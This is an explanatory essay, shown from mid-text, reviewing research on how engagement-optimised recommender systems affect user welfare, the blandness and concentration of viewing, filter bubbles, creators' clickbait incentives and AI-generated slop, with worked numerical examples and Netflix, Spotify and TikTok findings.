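All three feeds leave the user better off than not opening the app, because the formula already subtracts the value of the alternative. System 2 decides whether to open the app, and it expects some overrun. Someone who complains about wasting time on feed B and opens it again the next day is being sensible, because they gain 2.5 from the visit. They would gain 3.75 from feed A, but it isn't available to them.

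Continued use therefore shows only that a feed is better for the user than the alternative, perhaps only slightly. In feed A, with everything else held fixed, raising p from 0.7 to 0.8 increases engagement from 4.33 items to 6 but reduces utility from 1.67 to zero. Above 0.8, the user does better by staying away, so engagement drops to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when only moreishness varies, the setting with the most engagement always leaves the user with a utility of exactly zero. An engineer watching session lengths would see them climb steadily until the user quit, with no warning in the data.

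Gripping content is often better content, so a platform shouldn't necessarily make its content as unappealing to System 1 as possible. Suppose value rises with moreishness, so v = 3 + 2p, and keep q at 0.5. Utility then rises from 4 at p = 0 to 5 at p = 0.5, before falling to zero near p = 0.88, where engagement peaks at about 9.5 items. Up to p = 0.5, a platform that pursued engagement would help its users, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's four-attribute example.

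The floor of zero depends on the generous assumption that System 2 correctly predicts how much a visit will be worth. Someone who opens the app intending to stay five minutes, stays for an hour and expects to stay only five minutes tomorrow can keep coming back even if each visit leaves them worse off.

### Temptation and the choice of what to watch

The two-system model explains how long people stay. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, look instead at which item a person picks, which suits Netflix or YouTube's homepage better than a feed where seeing a post and consuming it are nearly the same thing. Each item has an enrichment e, the value the user gets from it, and a temptation t, its immediate pull. Both differ from person to person. The user picks the option with the highest choice score,

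$$\lambda e + (1-\lambda)\, t$$

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the user gives to enrichment when choosing. The options include whatever the user could do away from the platform. Anwar and colleagues assume that ratings follow the same formula with a larger λ, since people reflect more when they rate something than when they pick it. Even so, temptation can still colour a rating.

Here is an invented example, with λ = 0.25 for choosing and 0.75 for rating:

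| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 10 | 1 | 3.25 | 7.75 |
| Popular science show | 6 | 4 | 4.50 | 5.50 |
| Gossip clip | 2 | 8 | 6.50 | 3.50 |
| Another app | 1 | 5 | 4.00 | 2.00 |

A recommender that relies on ratings suggests the documentary, which the user turns down for the other app, getting an enrichment of 1. A recommender that relies on clicks suggests the gossip clip, which the user watches for an enrichment of 2. The best suggestion is the popular science show, which is tempting enough for the user to choose over the other app and gives an enrichment of 6. One of the three researchers had learned from experience that people don't always watch what they choose, having rented the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia* and returned it unwatched four months later.

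In this model, an extra recommendation can hurt the user. Adding the gossip clip beside the science show cuts the user's enrichment from 6 to 2, whereas in an ordinary model of choice the user could ignore the clip. The best recommendation also depends on what the user would otherwise be doing. For example, a student might otherwise be revising for an exam, which has an enrichment of 12, a temptation of 1 and a choice score of 3.75. The student would choose the science show over revision, so the platform should suggest the documentary, which the student will turn down in favour of revision.

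Anwar and colleagues prove that the best policy, given full knowledge of these quantities, is to recommend at each step the item with the highest expected enrichment after accounting for the user's alternatives. In simulations, this policy did better than ranking by clicks or by ratings. These results don't show that the model describes people, because the simulated users behaved as the model assumes, and in a test on real film ratings the researchers had to invent the click data. The simulations also produced a result that is awkward for critics of engagement, since ranking by clicks served users better than ranking by their ratings when the alternatives off the platform were more tempting and less enriching.

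### Which preference has authority?

Kleinberg and colleagues start from the perspective of the long-run self, and so treat what people want on reflection as their real interest. Anwar and colleagues leave open what enrichment consists of, which allows the same view. Neither group proves that reflection deserves this authority, and there are good reasons to doubt that it does.

People can plan badly. Someone who queues up three documentaries on Sunday may forget how tired they will be on Wednesday, and the action film they pick that night may be the better choice. People may also plan to watch serious films because they feel they should share the tastes of their parents or colleagues. Some preferences don't exist until somebody asks about them. Brown, who generally sides with reflection, accepts that people partly construct their considered desires, sometimes in answer to a question, so a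 survey may help to create the preference it records.

Survey answers can also describe an ideal or an intention, as *Alignment Revisited* (2025) notes. The young adults who designed feeds in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* reasoned about which values should be visible in shared information spaces. This is a different question from what they would like to read themselves.

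Behaviour can also show people something they had missed about themselves. Brown cites Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and Spotify suggested a playlist described as "sapphic". A system that relied only on her stated interests would presumably not have recommended these. Brown warns, however, that users rarely know why they see particular recommendations, and that a feed may reflect someone's neighbourhood rather than their character.

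The best experimental support for relying on behaviour to learn what people want comes from *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026). In the study, 267 American adults chose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf. The agent correctly predicted 74% of a person's decisions on a new set of lotteries when given their past choices, and 71% when given their instructions. Two past choices were enough to match the accuracy of the instructions. Much of the trouble was that people had difficulty putting their preferences into words, since instructions written by an AI for the same task did about as well as the choice data. When participants had to pick one of the two methods, they did no better than chance at picking the one that was more accurate for them.

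That counts against asking people what they want, but it doesn't address temptation. Ellis and Huang scored both methods by how well they predicted later choices, so behaviour was both the evidence and the standard. A recommender that learned to show someone videos they regret watching would pass the same test. Choosing between lotteries also involves little of the temptation that keeps people up late watching videos.

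The remaining objection is that overriding behaviour is paternalistic, because a company shouldn't decide that a user who keeps clicking on gossip would rather have science. Anwar and colleagues reply that any recommender must serve either the user's impulsive self or their planning self, so an engagement ranker isn't neutral either. They suggest letting new users choose between the two kinds of system, and predict that people would always choose the one that serves the planning self. The reply is sound, but the prediction depends on when people are asked. Someone who is planning ahead at sign-up might choose differently halfway through a series at midnight.

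A company that wrongly trusts clicks at least gives people something they chose, while one that wrongly guesses their ideals may give them something they want neither in the moment nor on reflection. A company should therefore have evidence of a lapse before it discounts what a user does, even though clicks aren't authoritative.

### Telling a lapse from a taste

Someone who simply likes a feed has no reason to pay for a tool that locks them out of it. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) tested for demand for such a tool in a 2020 experiment, described in *Digital addiction*. They recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook advertisements and installed an app that measured their phone use. A randomly chosen group could also use the app to set daily time limits for individual apps. New limits took effect the following day, and users usually could not override them immediately.

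Setting a limit was optional and unpaid, yet 89% of the group used the limit feature. Their social media use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average they were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the feature for another three weeks.

This evidence is unusually hard for either side to dismiss. Setting a limit is a choice with consequences, so defenders of revealed preference can't treat it as mere talk. Users also decide for themselves what to restrict, which avoids paternalism. The limits may have reflected some wishful thinking, since the researchers helped participants set them to match their stated ideals, and Allcott and colleagues think the effect would have been smaller without this help. But the effect held steady for the whole period, whereas people usually drop resolutions they don't mean.

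A separate treatment paid people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their social media use. They cut it by 39% while the payments lasted, and six weeks later they were still using social media 8% less than the control group. This shows that use is habit-forming, but a habit can still reflect a real taste, as when someone learns to enjoy playing an instrument. Allcott and colleagues put both results into an economic model and estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, accounted for 31% of participants' social media use, or 48 minutes a day.

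The estimate varied widely around the average. For 22% of participants it was under ten minutes a day, and for 13% it was over 100 minutes. About 42% had said beforehand that they didn't want to change how much they used their phones. A platform that discounted everyone's behaviour by a third would be wrong about most of them. The figures also predate the spread of short video feeds, and the participants were volunteers.

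Demand for limits is stronger evidence of what users want than a lack of demand. In their original analysis, Allcott and colleagues found that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems, and someone who doesn't expect to lapse won't ask for protection. This also undermines the zero floor in the two-system model, which depends on users predicting their own behaviour correctly. Responses to weak tools are hard to interpret too, because users who swipe away an easily dismissed reminder may be content, or the reminder may be ineffective. *SwitchTube* (2026), which describes a video app with adjustable self-imposed restrictions, cites findings that stricter self-control tools generally cut screen time more.

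*Before You Scroll Again* (2026) cites a finding that more than half of social media sessions conflict with other important goals. Such a conflict can be an ordinary trade-off rather than a lapse, since a person can knowingly put off the washing-up to watch a video and be right to do so.

Platforms could run cheaper tests. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest inserting a pause into the feed. The pause should make little difference to people who still want to be there, so if many leave when it appears, System 1 was probably keeping them there. Autoplay removes pauses, so if turning it on lengthens viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. Longer sessions with fewer visits are another warning sign, because System 2 controls the decision to come back.

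The platform can also survey people after sessions of different lengths. In the model, average utility for feed B is 2 after one item, rises to 2.9 after six, and falls below zero by the fifteenth. Such a decline suggests that people are staying too long. The same survey would not reveal the fault in feed C, where longer sessions go with higher utility throughout. Its users are right to stay as long as they do, but they can't know that feed A would have given them more utility in less than half as many items. To find that out, the platform would have to show feed A to some of them and ask both groups how much they had valued their visit.

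## Why do recommendations become bland?

A click doesn't measure how much a viewer valued a film. Suppose that out of 100 people, 60 would watch film A and value it at 1 each, while 10 would watch film B and value it at 20 each. Showing A to everyone produces 60 plays and 60 units of value, while showing B to everyone produces 10 plays and 200 units of value. A system that could identify the ten people who would watch B could show it to them and A to the rest. One that can't identify them, and ranks by expected engagement, shows A to everyone and so never collects the data it would need to identify them.

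### Popular and niche items

Omar Besbes, Yash Kanoria and Akshit Kumar model this problem in *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024). On each visit, a platform shows the user two items, and the user picks one of them or leaves. A popular item has the same known value for everyone. A niche item is worth (1−p)/p to a share p of users and −1 to the rest. If p is 0.01, for example, one user in 100 values the niche item at 99, and the other 99 would rather leave than watch it. The average value across all users is zero whatever p is, because the few large gains balance the many small losses. The platform doesn't know at first which kind of user it has, and can learn only from what the user picks.

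Users' moods vary, so the model gives each option a probability. If the two items are worth v₁ and v₂ to the user and leaving is worth zero, the chance of picking item i follows the "logit" formula

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{v_i}}{1 + e^{v_1} + e^{v_2}}$$

Engagement is the probability that the user picks either item. Utility is the expected value of the user's best option, including the effect of mood. On a scale where an empty screen gives zero, it equals

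$$U = \ln\left(1 + e^{v_1} + e^{v_2}\right)$$

With a popular item worth 1 and p close to zero, a single visit works out like this:

| Slate | Engagement | Utility of a typical user | Average utility of all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two popular items | 0.845 | 1.86 | 1.86 |
| One popular, one niche | 0.755 | 1.41 | 2.41 |

The mixed slate is worse for nearly everyone, but its average utility is higher because the few niche lovers gain so much. Their gain hardly affects engagement, which can't exceed 1. A niche lover who sees two popular items already picks one of them 84.5% of the time, so showing them something they love can add at most 15.5 percentage points, whether they value it at 20 or 20,000. Every other user's engagement falls by about 9 percentage points. Theorem 1 in the paper shows that if p is small enough, showing only popular items maximises engagement.

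### What it costs to explore

Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar propose a different policy, PEAR, which starts by showing each new user one popular item and one niche item. After every visit, it updates the probability that the user is a niche lover. It keeps showing the niche item while that probability is high enough, and otherwise switches to two popular items.

When p is close to zero, the switch usually comes after one visit. A niche lover practically always picks the niche item, so a user who skips it even once is almost certainly not a niche lover. Typical users pick it 9% of the time on a whim, which prolongs the test, but on average they see it only 1.1 times. Picking it is weaker evidence than skipping it. If one user in 1,000 is a niche lover, someone who has picked the niche item once has a 1.1% chance of being one. The chance rises to 11% after two picks in a row, 58% after three, and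 94% after four.

The cost of this test comes early and the benefit lasts, so the result depends on how much the platform cares about later visits. The model expresses this as a discount factor, the weight on each visit relative to the one before. With a factor of 0.99, the future counts for about as much as 100 visits at full weight. The paper reports that PEAR then lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises utility by 53.4%, compared with showing only popular items. The same formulas give the other two rows here:

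| Discount factor | Change in engagement | Change in average utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (one visit only) | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |

A company that cares only about engagement might also explore if the niche has a large enough audience. At a discount factor of 0.99, finding a niche lover gains about 15.5 engagements, while testing a typical user loses about 0.1. Testing increases engagement overall once niche lovers make up more than about 0.6% of users. At a discount factor of 0.9, the threshold is about 6%. So the model predicts bland recommendations where niche audiences are very small or companies are impatient.

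The model also has only one niche, while a real catalogue has thousands. If a recommender tested 100 niches one at a time in the same way, a user who liked none of them would see an unappealing second item on about 110 visits.

### Who gets the extra utility

The 53.4% is an average, and almost no user experiences a change close to it. With p = 0.001 and a discount factor of 0.99, 999 out of 1,000 users lose about 0.5 units each from a total of 186, or roughly 0.3%, while the remaining user gains about 99,700 units. Adding these gains and losses together assumes that one person can get 999 times as much from a niche item as other people get from a popular one, and can keep doing so over repeated visits.

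If the niche item were worth 20 to that one user instead of 999, which is still 20 times the value of an ordinary recommendation, exploring would raise average utility by 0.7%. That is a much weaker case against engagement ranking. It is also odd that a user who would get 999 units from an item doesn't go looking for it. The model assumes everyone's alternative is worth zero, but real enthusiasts have search engines and friends with the same hobby. The case against engagement ranking is stronger for things that people don't know they would love.

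Other distributions of taste give smaller gains. Suppose that a niche item's value follows a power law, or Pareto distribution, shifted down by 1 so that its average is still zero. A higher tail exponent means a thinner tail. If the platform could learn every user's value for free, and showed two niche items to anyone who preferred them, utility would rise by these amounts:

| Tail exponent | Users who prefer niche items | Rise in average utility |
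|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 3.3% | 36% |
| 1.5 | 6.8% | 14% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 6.4% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 1.8% |

The comparable figure for the original model is 53.7%, so its two-value distribution is close to the most favourable case for exploring. Learning would also be slower with a power law, because many users would like niche items only slightly more than popular ones, and a single choice would reveal little about their preferences.

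Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2025), in *Impact of Rankings and Personalized Recommendations in Marketplaces*, examine how much a personalised recommendation improves on a list that is the same for everyone. They split an item's value into a quality that everyone agrees on, with weight 1−ρ, and a personal fit, with weight ρ. A common list does little harm when people have similar tastes. If quality and fit follow the same normal distribution and the catalogue is large, the best personalised pick is only about 3% better than the top of the common list at ρ = 0.2, but it is 41% better at ρ = 0.5 and about four times as good at ρ = 0.8.

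With exponential distributions, which have thicker tails than normal distributions, the change is abrupt. In a very large catalogue, personalisation then adds almost nothing when ρ is below 0.5, because the best items are the ones with exceptional quality.

A shared ranking becomes worse than a personalised one when only one person can have each item, as with holiday flats, because it sends everyone after the same few. Besbes and colleagues prove that a shared ranking then changes who gets the good items without raising average welfare, while information about personal fit raises it by directing people to different items.

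### Why systems fall back on hits

A shortage of data on less popular items can also make recommendations bland. Recommenders learn from records of what people watched or bought, and popular items generate far more of those records. As a result, recommenders tend to suggest hits more than users' tastes justify, a tendency researchers call popularity bias.

Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, model a recommender that tries to identify each user's best title and falls back on a hit when it fails. In an invented example, a hit is worth 2 to some user. A documentary is worth 1 to the average person but 3 to this user, whose particular liking for its subject adds 2. The system has only patchy evidence of that liking, so it reasonably discounts it. If it counts 30% of the liking, it values the documentary at 1.6 and recommends the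 hit. If a better model lets it count 60%, it values the documentary at 2.2 and recommends that instead. But even at 60%, it values an obscure film worth −2 to the average person and 3 to this user at only 1, so it would still recommend the hit over that film.

A shortage of one type of item can perpetuate itself, because a system that rarely shows that type gets little evidence about who would like it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* describes a welfare campaign on a short-video platform that used "sleep reminder" videos, in which celebrities urged viewers to go to bed. For a week, the platform raised the ranking scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random group of users. Late-night use rose by 14.75% in that group and overall use by 2.18%, and engagement stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended. The researchers' explanation is that the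 system had been showing some users too few celebrity videos, and the campaign got around this shortage.

The campaign was in effect the kind of exploration that PEAR does deliberately, but it kept people up later. PEAR's utility gain depends on the assumption that users' choices reflect their real interests, which is doubtful for choices made at three in the morning.

### What happened at Netflix

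Recommendations account for about 80% of viewing on Netflix. Two recent papers, both involving Netflix employees, have measured how recommendations affect the spread of viewing across titles. Both use the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of every title's share of viewing. The index is 0.01 if 100 titles have equal shares and 1 if one title has all the viewing.

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026; first published in 2025) estimates a model of viewing choices from data on about two million American Netflix subscribers over five weeks in early 2025. It then simulates replacing Netflix's recommender system with a simpler one. Engagement here means the probability that a subscriber watches anything on a given day.

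| Replacement system | Change in engagement | Change in concentration of viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |
| The most popular titles, the same for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| Matrix factorisation, a personalised method from about 2015 | −4% | +37.5% |

Compared with a popularity list, the current system gets more engagement and spreads it more widely. A 42.5% rise in the index is equivalent to dividing viewing equally among 30% fewer titles. But personalisation alone doesn't explain the difference, since matrix factorisation is also personalised and concentrates viewing nearly as much as the popularity list. Zielnicki and colleagues used a basic, untuned version of matrix factorisation, which may make this older approach look worse than it was in practice.

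With random recommendations, viewing would be only 2.5% less concentrated than it is now, so most of the concentration seems to come from what subscribers prefer and search for rather than from the ranking. Years of earlier recommendations may have partly shaped those preferences, and simulating a different system doesn't remove that influence.

These results come from simulations, but the model also predicted real behaviour well in a demanding test. In a separate experiment with about a million people in each group, Netflix showed some categories of title more often and others less. The model's predictions of which titles people would switch to had a correlation of 0.86 with their actual choices.

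Aridor and colleagues have direct experimental evidence from Netflix. From February to April 2025, in an experiment with 8.6 million subscribers, Netflix froze the recommender for some and gave others every improvement its engineers released. After 60 days, recommendations were 5.7% less concentrated in the group with the improvements, and plays were 1.2% less concentrated. That group also spent 0.37% more time viewing and watched 1.2% more distinct titles. The system optimised for engagement signals such as plays and thumbs-up ratings, and none of the changes was meant to help less popular titles.

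In this case, better optimisation of engagement made recommendations less bland. Theorem 1 doesn't rule this out, because it concerns the downside of testing a new user's tastes. Netflix's engineers mostly got more out of data the company already had, which didn't require showing anyone unappealing titles.

The benefits went to titles in the middle of the catalogue, like the documentary in the example. The most-watched 5% of titles lost share, the rest of the top half gained it, and the bottom half barely changed. Zielnicki and colleagues likewise found that targeting helps moderately popular titles most. Better prediction has so far failed to help items with tiny, devoted audiences, which the popular-and-niche model depends on.

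It is less clear whether subscribers got more enjoyment from what they watched. Those given the improved recommendations watched 1.3% more titles for at least half an hour (or to the end, if shorter) and gave 0.57% more positive ratings, but the proportion of plays that earned a positive rating fell slightly. Aridor and colleagues suggest that better recommendations prompted people to try extra titles they liked less than their usual choices. Zielnicki and colleagues decline to draw precise conclusions about subscribers' welfare.

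### Alike, or narrow?

A recommender can make people's viewing more alike, and it can make each person's viewing narrower. Complaints about bland feeds often run the two together, but one can increase while the other decreases. *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (2024) separates them by measuring how much users differ from one another and how much each user's own consumption varies. It defines the strength of a filter bubble as

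$$\frac{\text{variance of users' average tastes}}{\text{average variance within a user's consumption}}$$

Suppose films lie on a scale from 0 for light comedy to 10 for horror. Ann's films average 2 and Bo's average 8, each with a variance of 4. The variance of the two averages is 9, so the ratio of between-person to within-person variance is 9/4, or 2.25. If a recommender moves both averages to 5 and keeps each person's variance at 4, the ratio falls to zero, and Ann and Bo watch the same mixture. If it instead keeps the original averages and cuts each person's variance to 1, the ratio rises to 9, and Ann watches almost only comedies while Bo watches almost only horror.

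An older experiment on Spotify is a clear case of the second kind. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) reports that some users received podcast recommendations based on their music listening, while others saw podcasts popular in their demographic group. Personalisation raised the number of podcast streams by 28.90%. It reduced the diversity of the average user's streams by 11.51%, but increased the diversity of streams across all users by 5.96% as users became less alike.

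Popularity-driven systems tend to make users more alike without significantly narrowing what each of them consumes. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) summarises earlier work as showing this pattern in traditional algorithms. It also cites a finding that broad categories can hide narrowing. For example, the proportions of sport, cooking and travel in someone's feed may stay steady while the cooking videos all become about sourdough.

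The most detailed recent comparison of shopping and music is a simulation study, *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026). It started with real purchases by 1,021 Amazon customers and real listening by 366 users of the music service Last.fm, then simulated two more years of choices with eight recommenders. It retrained each recommender every month and varied how often people followed the recommendations.

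The same recommendation algorithm can homogenise one market and leave another nearly unchanged. In the shopping data, following recommendations made customers' purchases more alike. With the three recommenders that had the strongest effect, the average overlap between two customers' purchases more than doubled as customers went from never following recommendations to always following them. One of the three, SpectralCF, raised the Gini coefficient of total purchases, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, from 0.71 to 0.95. When customers followed its recommendations 80% of the time instead of 20%, sales of coffee, the top-selling item, rose by 36% and sales of electrical outlets fell by 86%. In the music data, the overlap between listeners never rose by more than about 15%, and one simple recommender slightly reduced it.

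Barlacchi and colleagues also found that each person's consumption became less evenly spread over the two years, which they attribute to the feedback loop between users and recommender. That conclusion looks too strong, because the decline occurred at every rate of following recommendations, including zero. When the simulated users choose on their own, 40% of the options they consider are things they have often chosen before, so habit alone could produce much of the narrowing. Users who followed recommendations more also had more evenly spread consumption at the end, clearly in music and slightly in shopping.

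Audits of live video platforms face a similar difficulty. *PersonaAct* (2026) used AI agents to imitate users with particular interests on new accounts at the Chinese video site Bilibili. The recommended videos became less varied as the agents watched more. Some of this narrowing is to be expected, since any competent recommender has to offer new users a wide range of videos until it learns what they like. To show that the narrowing goes too far, an audit would have to compare the later feed with what the user wants, but an imitation user has no preferences beyond those in its script.

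AI shopping agents may once again lead different users to the same products. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) describes tests in which agents chose products for a shopper. In some categories they mostly bought a few products, and they never bought certain brands, such as Amazon Basics among staplers. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, market shares shifted substantially, and the model's bias moved from the bottom row of the page to the top. Shoppers relying on that model would all have started buying differently at once, even though their preferences had not changed.

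## How do creators respond to engagement ranking?

Netflix's experiments changed which titles subscribers saw from a fixed catalogue, a reasonable design for films over 60 days. On a platform where anyone can post, however, people notice which videos do well and make more like them, so a ranking rule also changes which videos get made. A test on a fixed catalogue does not measure this effect, which may be larger than the effect on which videos users see.

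A/B tests tend to miss how creators respond to a new ranking. Suppose a platform tries a new ranking on 1% of viewers, and videos with shocking titles get 30% more views from those viewers. A creator who uses such titles gains about 0.3% in total views, too little to notice. Once the platform extends the ranking to everyone, the gain is 30%, and creators have a good reason to rewrite their titles. Even if some had done so during the test, both groups of viewers would have seen the new titles, so comparing the groups would not have revealed the change.

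### A contest in quality and tricks

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model creators as rivals for a recommendation. Each creator makes one item and chooses an amount of quality, x, and an amount of gaming tricks, y, such as a sensational headline. In their main example,

$$\text{engagement} = x + y, \qquad \text{cost} = x + \gamma y, \qquad \text{utility} = x - \frac{y}{t} + \alpha$$

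Here γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) is the effort a unit of tricks takes relative to a unit of quality, t is the user's tolerance for tricks, and α is what the user gains from an item made with no effort, compared with leaving the platform. Winning the recommendation is worth 1 to a creator. The platform recommends the item with the highest engagement among those that give the user a utility of at least zero, because the user would skip an item with negative utility.

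When there are two creators, tricks are free (γ = 0), and α and t both equal 1, each creator uses as many tricks as the user will tolerate. An item with no quality can carry one unit of tricks before its utility falls to zero. Each further unit requires another unit of quality to keep the user from leaving, so the highest-quality items also use the most tricks, such as sensational headlines.

No creator will spend more than 1 on quality, since a recommendation is worth only 1. No fixed amount is safe, because a rival could win by spending slightly more. In equilibrium, where neither creator can gain by changing strategy alone, each picks a quality level at random between 0 and 1. The user gets the better of the two items, which has an average quality of 2/3, and the user's utility is zero.

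The paper's formulas also show what happens if the platform ranks by quality, or picks at random among the items that users would accept:

| Ranking | Quality | Tricks | Engagement | User utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement | 0.67 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 0 |
| By quality | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Under random recommendations, creators gain nothing from effort, so they make none and the user gets the basic value of 1. Users are worse off with engagement ranking, even though the items are better made. Immorlica and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of creators and any γ in the permitted range, provided that all users have the same tolerance and α is above zero. If effortless content is worth nothing to users, they get zero value under both methods. When users differ in tolerance, either method can be better for them. The researchers show this in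 a version of the contest based on the two-system model of Kleinberg and colleagues, with span as the quality and moreishness as the trick.

This is only a weak argument for random feeds, which do well here because effortless items are pleasant and each creator makes only one. If creators could post as often as they liked, random recommendations would reward whoever posted most.

The model also assumes that users can judge an item before they consume it, which is optimistic, since clickbait works by misleading them. This assumption keeps utility from falling below zero. It also makes quality rise with tricks, because creators add quality only to keep users who would otherwise see the tricks and leave. If users couldn't see the tricks, creators could use them without adding quality.

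### Making tricks costlier

One might expect quality to improve if tricks cost creators more. In this model it gets worse. With the other numbers unchanged, the results under engagement ranking are:

| Cost of tricks (γ) | Quality | Tricks | User utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.34 | 1.32 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.06 | 0.08 |

When tricks use part of a creator's budget, they leave less for quality. If tricks use none of it, the creator who spends the most puts the whole budget of 1 into quality. If each unit of tricks uses 0.5 of the budget (γ = 0.5), that creator spends 0.67 on 1.33 units of tricks and has only 0.33 left for quality. Creators keep using tricks because they still raise engagement with less of the budget than quality would.

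Immorlica and colleagues infer that platforms could improve quality by publishing their ranking metrics, since creators would then spend less effort working out how to game them. But the last column of the table shows that users do slightly better when tricks take more effort, because they encounter fewer of them. In this example, publishing the metric would improve the quality of items without benefiting users.

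### When chasing engagement loses engagement

With identical users, engagement ranking produces the most engagement, but it can produce less than quality ranking when users differ widely in their tolerance for lurid content. A creator then has to choose between a mild item that everyone accepts and a lurid one that wins the tolerant users but drives the others away. With N well-separated types of user, each creator in effect aims at one type, can expect to win only about 1/N of the users, and so invests only about 1/N in quality. In the case that Immorlica and colleagues construct, average quality is at most 1/N under engagement ranking (0.1 with ten types) and 2/3 under quality ranking.

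With a very large number of types in their example, average engagement works out to about 0.34 under engagement ranking and 0.67 under quality ranking. About 26% of users find nothing they are willing to watch. But the example has only two creators and free tricks, and the types are spaced to produce the effect. With many creators, most users would probably find something aimed at them, and the loss of engagement could disappear.

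Other models reach conclusions more favourable to platforms. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) models a recommender that can show some viewers items that aren't worth their attention. The extra audience gives creators a reason to improve those items, which benefits the viewers who value them most. Both models treat attention as the creators' reward, but they differ in what creators must do to earn it.

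Immorlica and colleagues tested one prediction, that tricks and quality go together, on data from Milli, Carroll and colleagues' survey of Twitter users, in which 1,730 people answered questions about the top ten tweets in their ranked and chronological feeds. They measured tricks by the tweet author's apparent anger and quality by the number of likes. The rank correlation between the two was 0.131 in ranked feeds and 0.086 in chronological ones, but only 0.004 for non-political tweets in chronological feeds.

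These correlations are weak, and likes are a poor measure of quality. If anger attracts likes, angry tweets will get more of them whether or not they are better. The check can't distinguish that explanation from the one in the model.

### Why experiments on readers may find little

Many feed experiments change what a sample of users sees and then look for changes in those users. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that such experiments leave out a second effect. Ranking rewards some messages, people learn what spreads, and the posts available to everyone gradually change as a result. Clementson calls this a "selection environment".

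During the 2020 US election, researchers changed the Facebook and Instagram feeds of some users and found no measurable effect on several political attitudes over three months. But the reordered feeds still contained posts by people who had spent years learning what the usual ranking rewards. The experiment measured the effect of changing individual users' feeds while everyone in it had the same supply of posts.

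AdNews' *STUDY* (2026) reports a similar result. Researchers cut exposure to untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram by about 70% for more than 15,000 users over three months, and found no measurable effect on belief in false claims, trust in mainstream media or polarisation. The publishers of those sources kept nearly all their audience, so they had no reason to behave differently.

Clementson's article is a commentary and has no new measurements of the supply of posts. It shows how weak effects on readers could coexist with a large effect on what people post. But the null results also fit a simpler explanation, that a few months of different posts don't change most people's minds. Choosing between these explanations requires evidence about creators.

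### Have creators changed what they make?

There is decent evidence that some styles of video get more views. *Auditing Engagement Incentives in the Kidfluencer Ecosystem* (2026) used a machine-learning model to label videos from 56 channels centred on children. Videos with "emotional bait" had 65.6% more views than other videos on the same channel. Comparing within channels matters because differences between channels accounted for about 74% of the variation in views (on a logarithmic scale).

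*Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026) reviews research in which some creators thought that algorithms favoured provocative or controversial content and adjusted their work to suit. Some also thought that toxic comments under a video could help it spread.

These findings make the supply-side explanation plausible, but neither study followed the same creators through a change in ranking. The extra views could come mainly from viewers' tastes rather than from ranking. Families may also film their most emotional videos when something important has happened, which would attract viewers under any system. And creators can be wrong about algorithms they can't inspect. A better test would track creators' work before and after a platform changed its ranking, and compare it with the work of similar creators on a platform that didn't.

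### AI-generated filler

Video generators have made it much cheaper to respond to a ranking rule. In the model of Immorlica and colleagues, cheaper production is beneficial because halving the cost of quality doubles how much quality creators supply. But this result depends on each creator making only one item, and a real creator can make hundreds and needs only a few to succeed. If a clip costs $1 to generate and one in 1,000 earns $2,000, the maker brings in an average of $2 a clip, while the other 999 take up places in people's feeds.

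*After One-Click Video* (2026) models how a flood of mass-produced clips affects which videos get promoted. Many video platforms show a new upload to a small trial audience and promote it if the early figures are good. These figures reflect the cover and the first few seconds better than the rest of the video. In the paper's simple model, mass producers design clips that just pass the trial. When the amount of new content triples, good content falls to about 7% of the most heavily promoted pool. This result depends heavily on the assumption that all the added clips pass.

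*Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026) describes "AI slop" as a term for low-effort, mass-produced and derivative AI content. It gives the example of a one-minute melodrama about a jilted ginger cat, which has had 186.5 million views.

For *The TikTok AI Slop Report*, which uses data from May 2026, Kapwing opened a new TikTok account and classed 294 of the first 500 videos it was shown (59%) as AI slop. In an earlier test with a new YouTube account, it had counted 104 out of 500 Shorts (21%). Kapwing also checked 10,742 videos featured on TikTok's pages for popular tags. Slop made up 57.4% of the children's videos and 35.0% of those on science and education, but only 1.3% of fashion videos.

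Each feed test used a single account, so the results may depend heavily on the account's location and how the person scrolled. A new account also shows what TikTok offers before it has data on someone's tastes, which may be very different from an established user's feed. Kapwing's definition is also a problem, because it counted any video with obviously AI-generated visuals, however carefully made, and would have missed AI footage that looked real. Kapwing sells AI video tools, as The Decoder's *One in five YouTube Shorts shown to new users is AI-generated slop* points out, so it isn't an obvious opponent of the technology, though a study like this is also good publicity.

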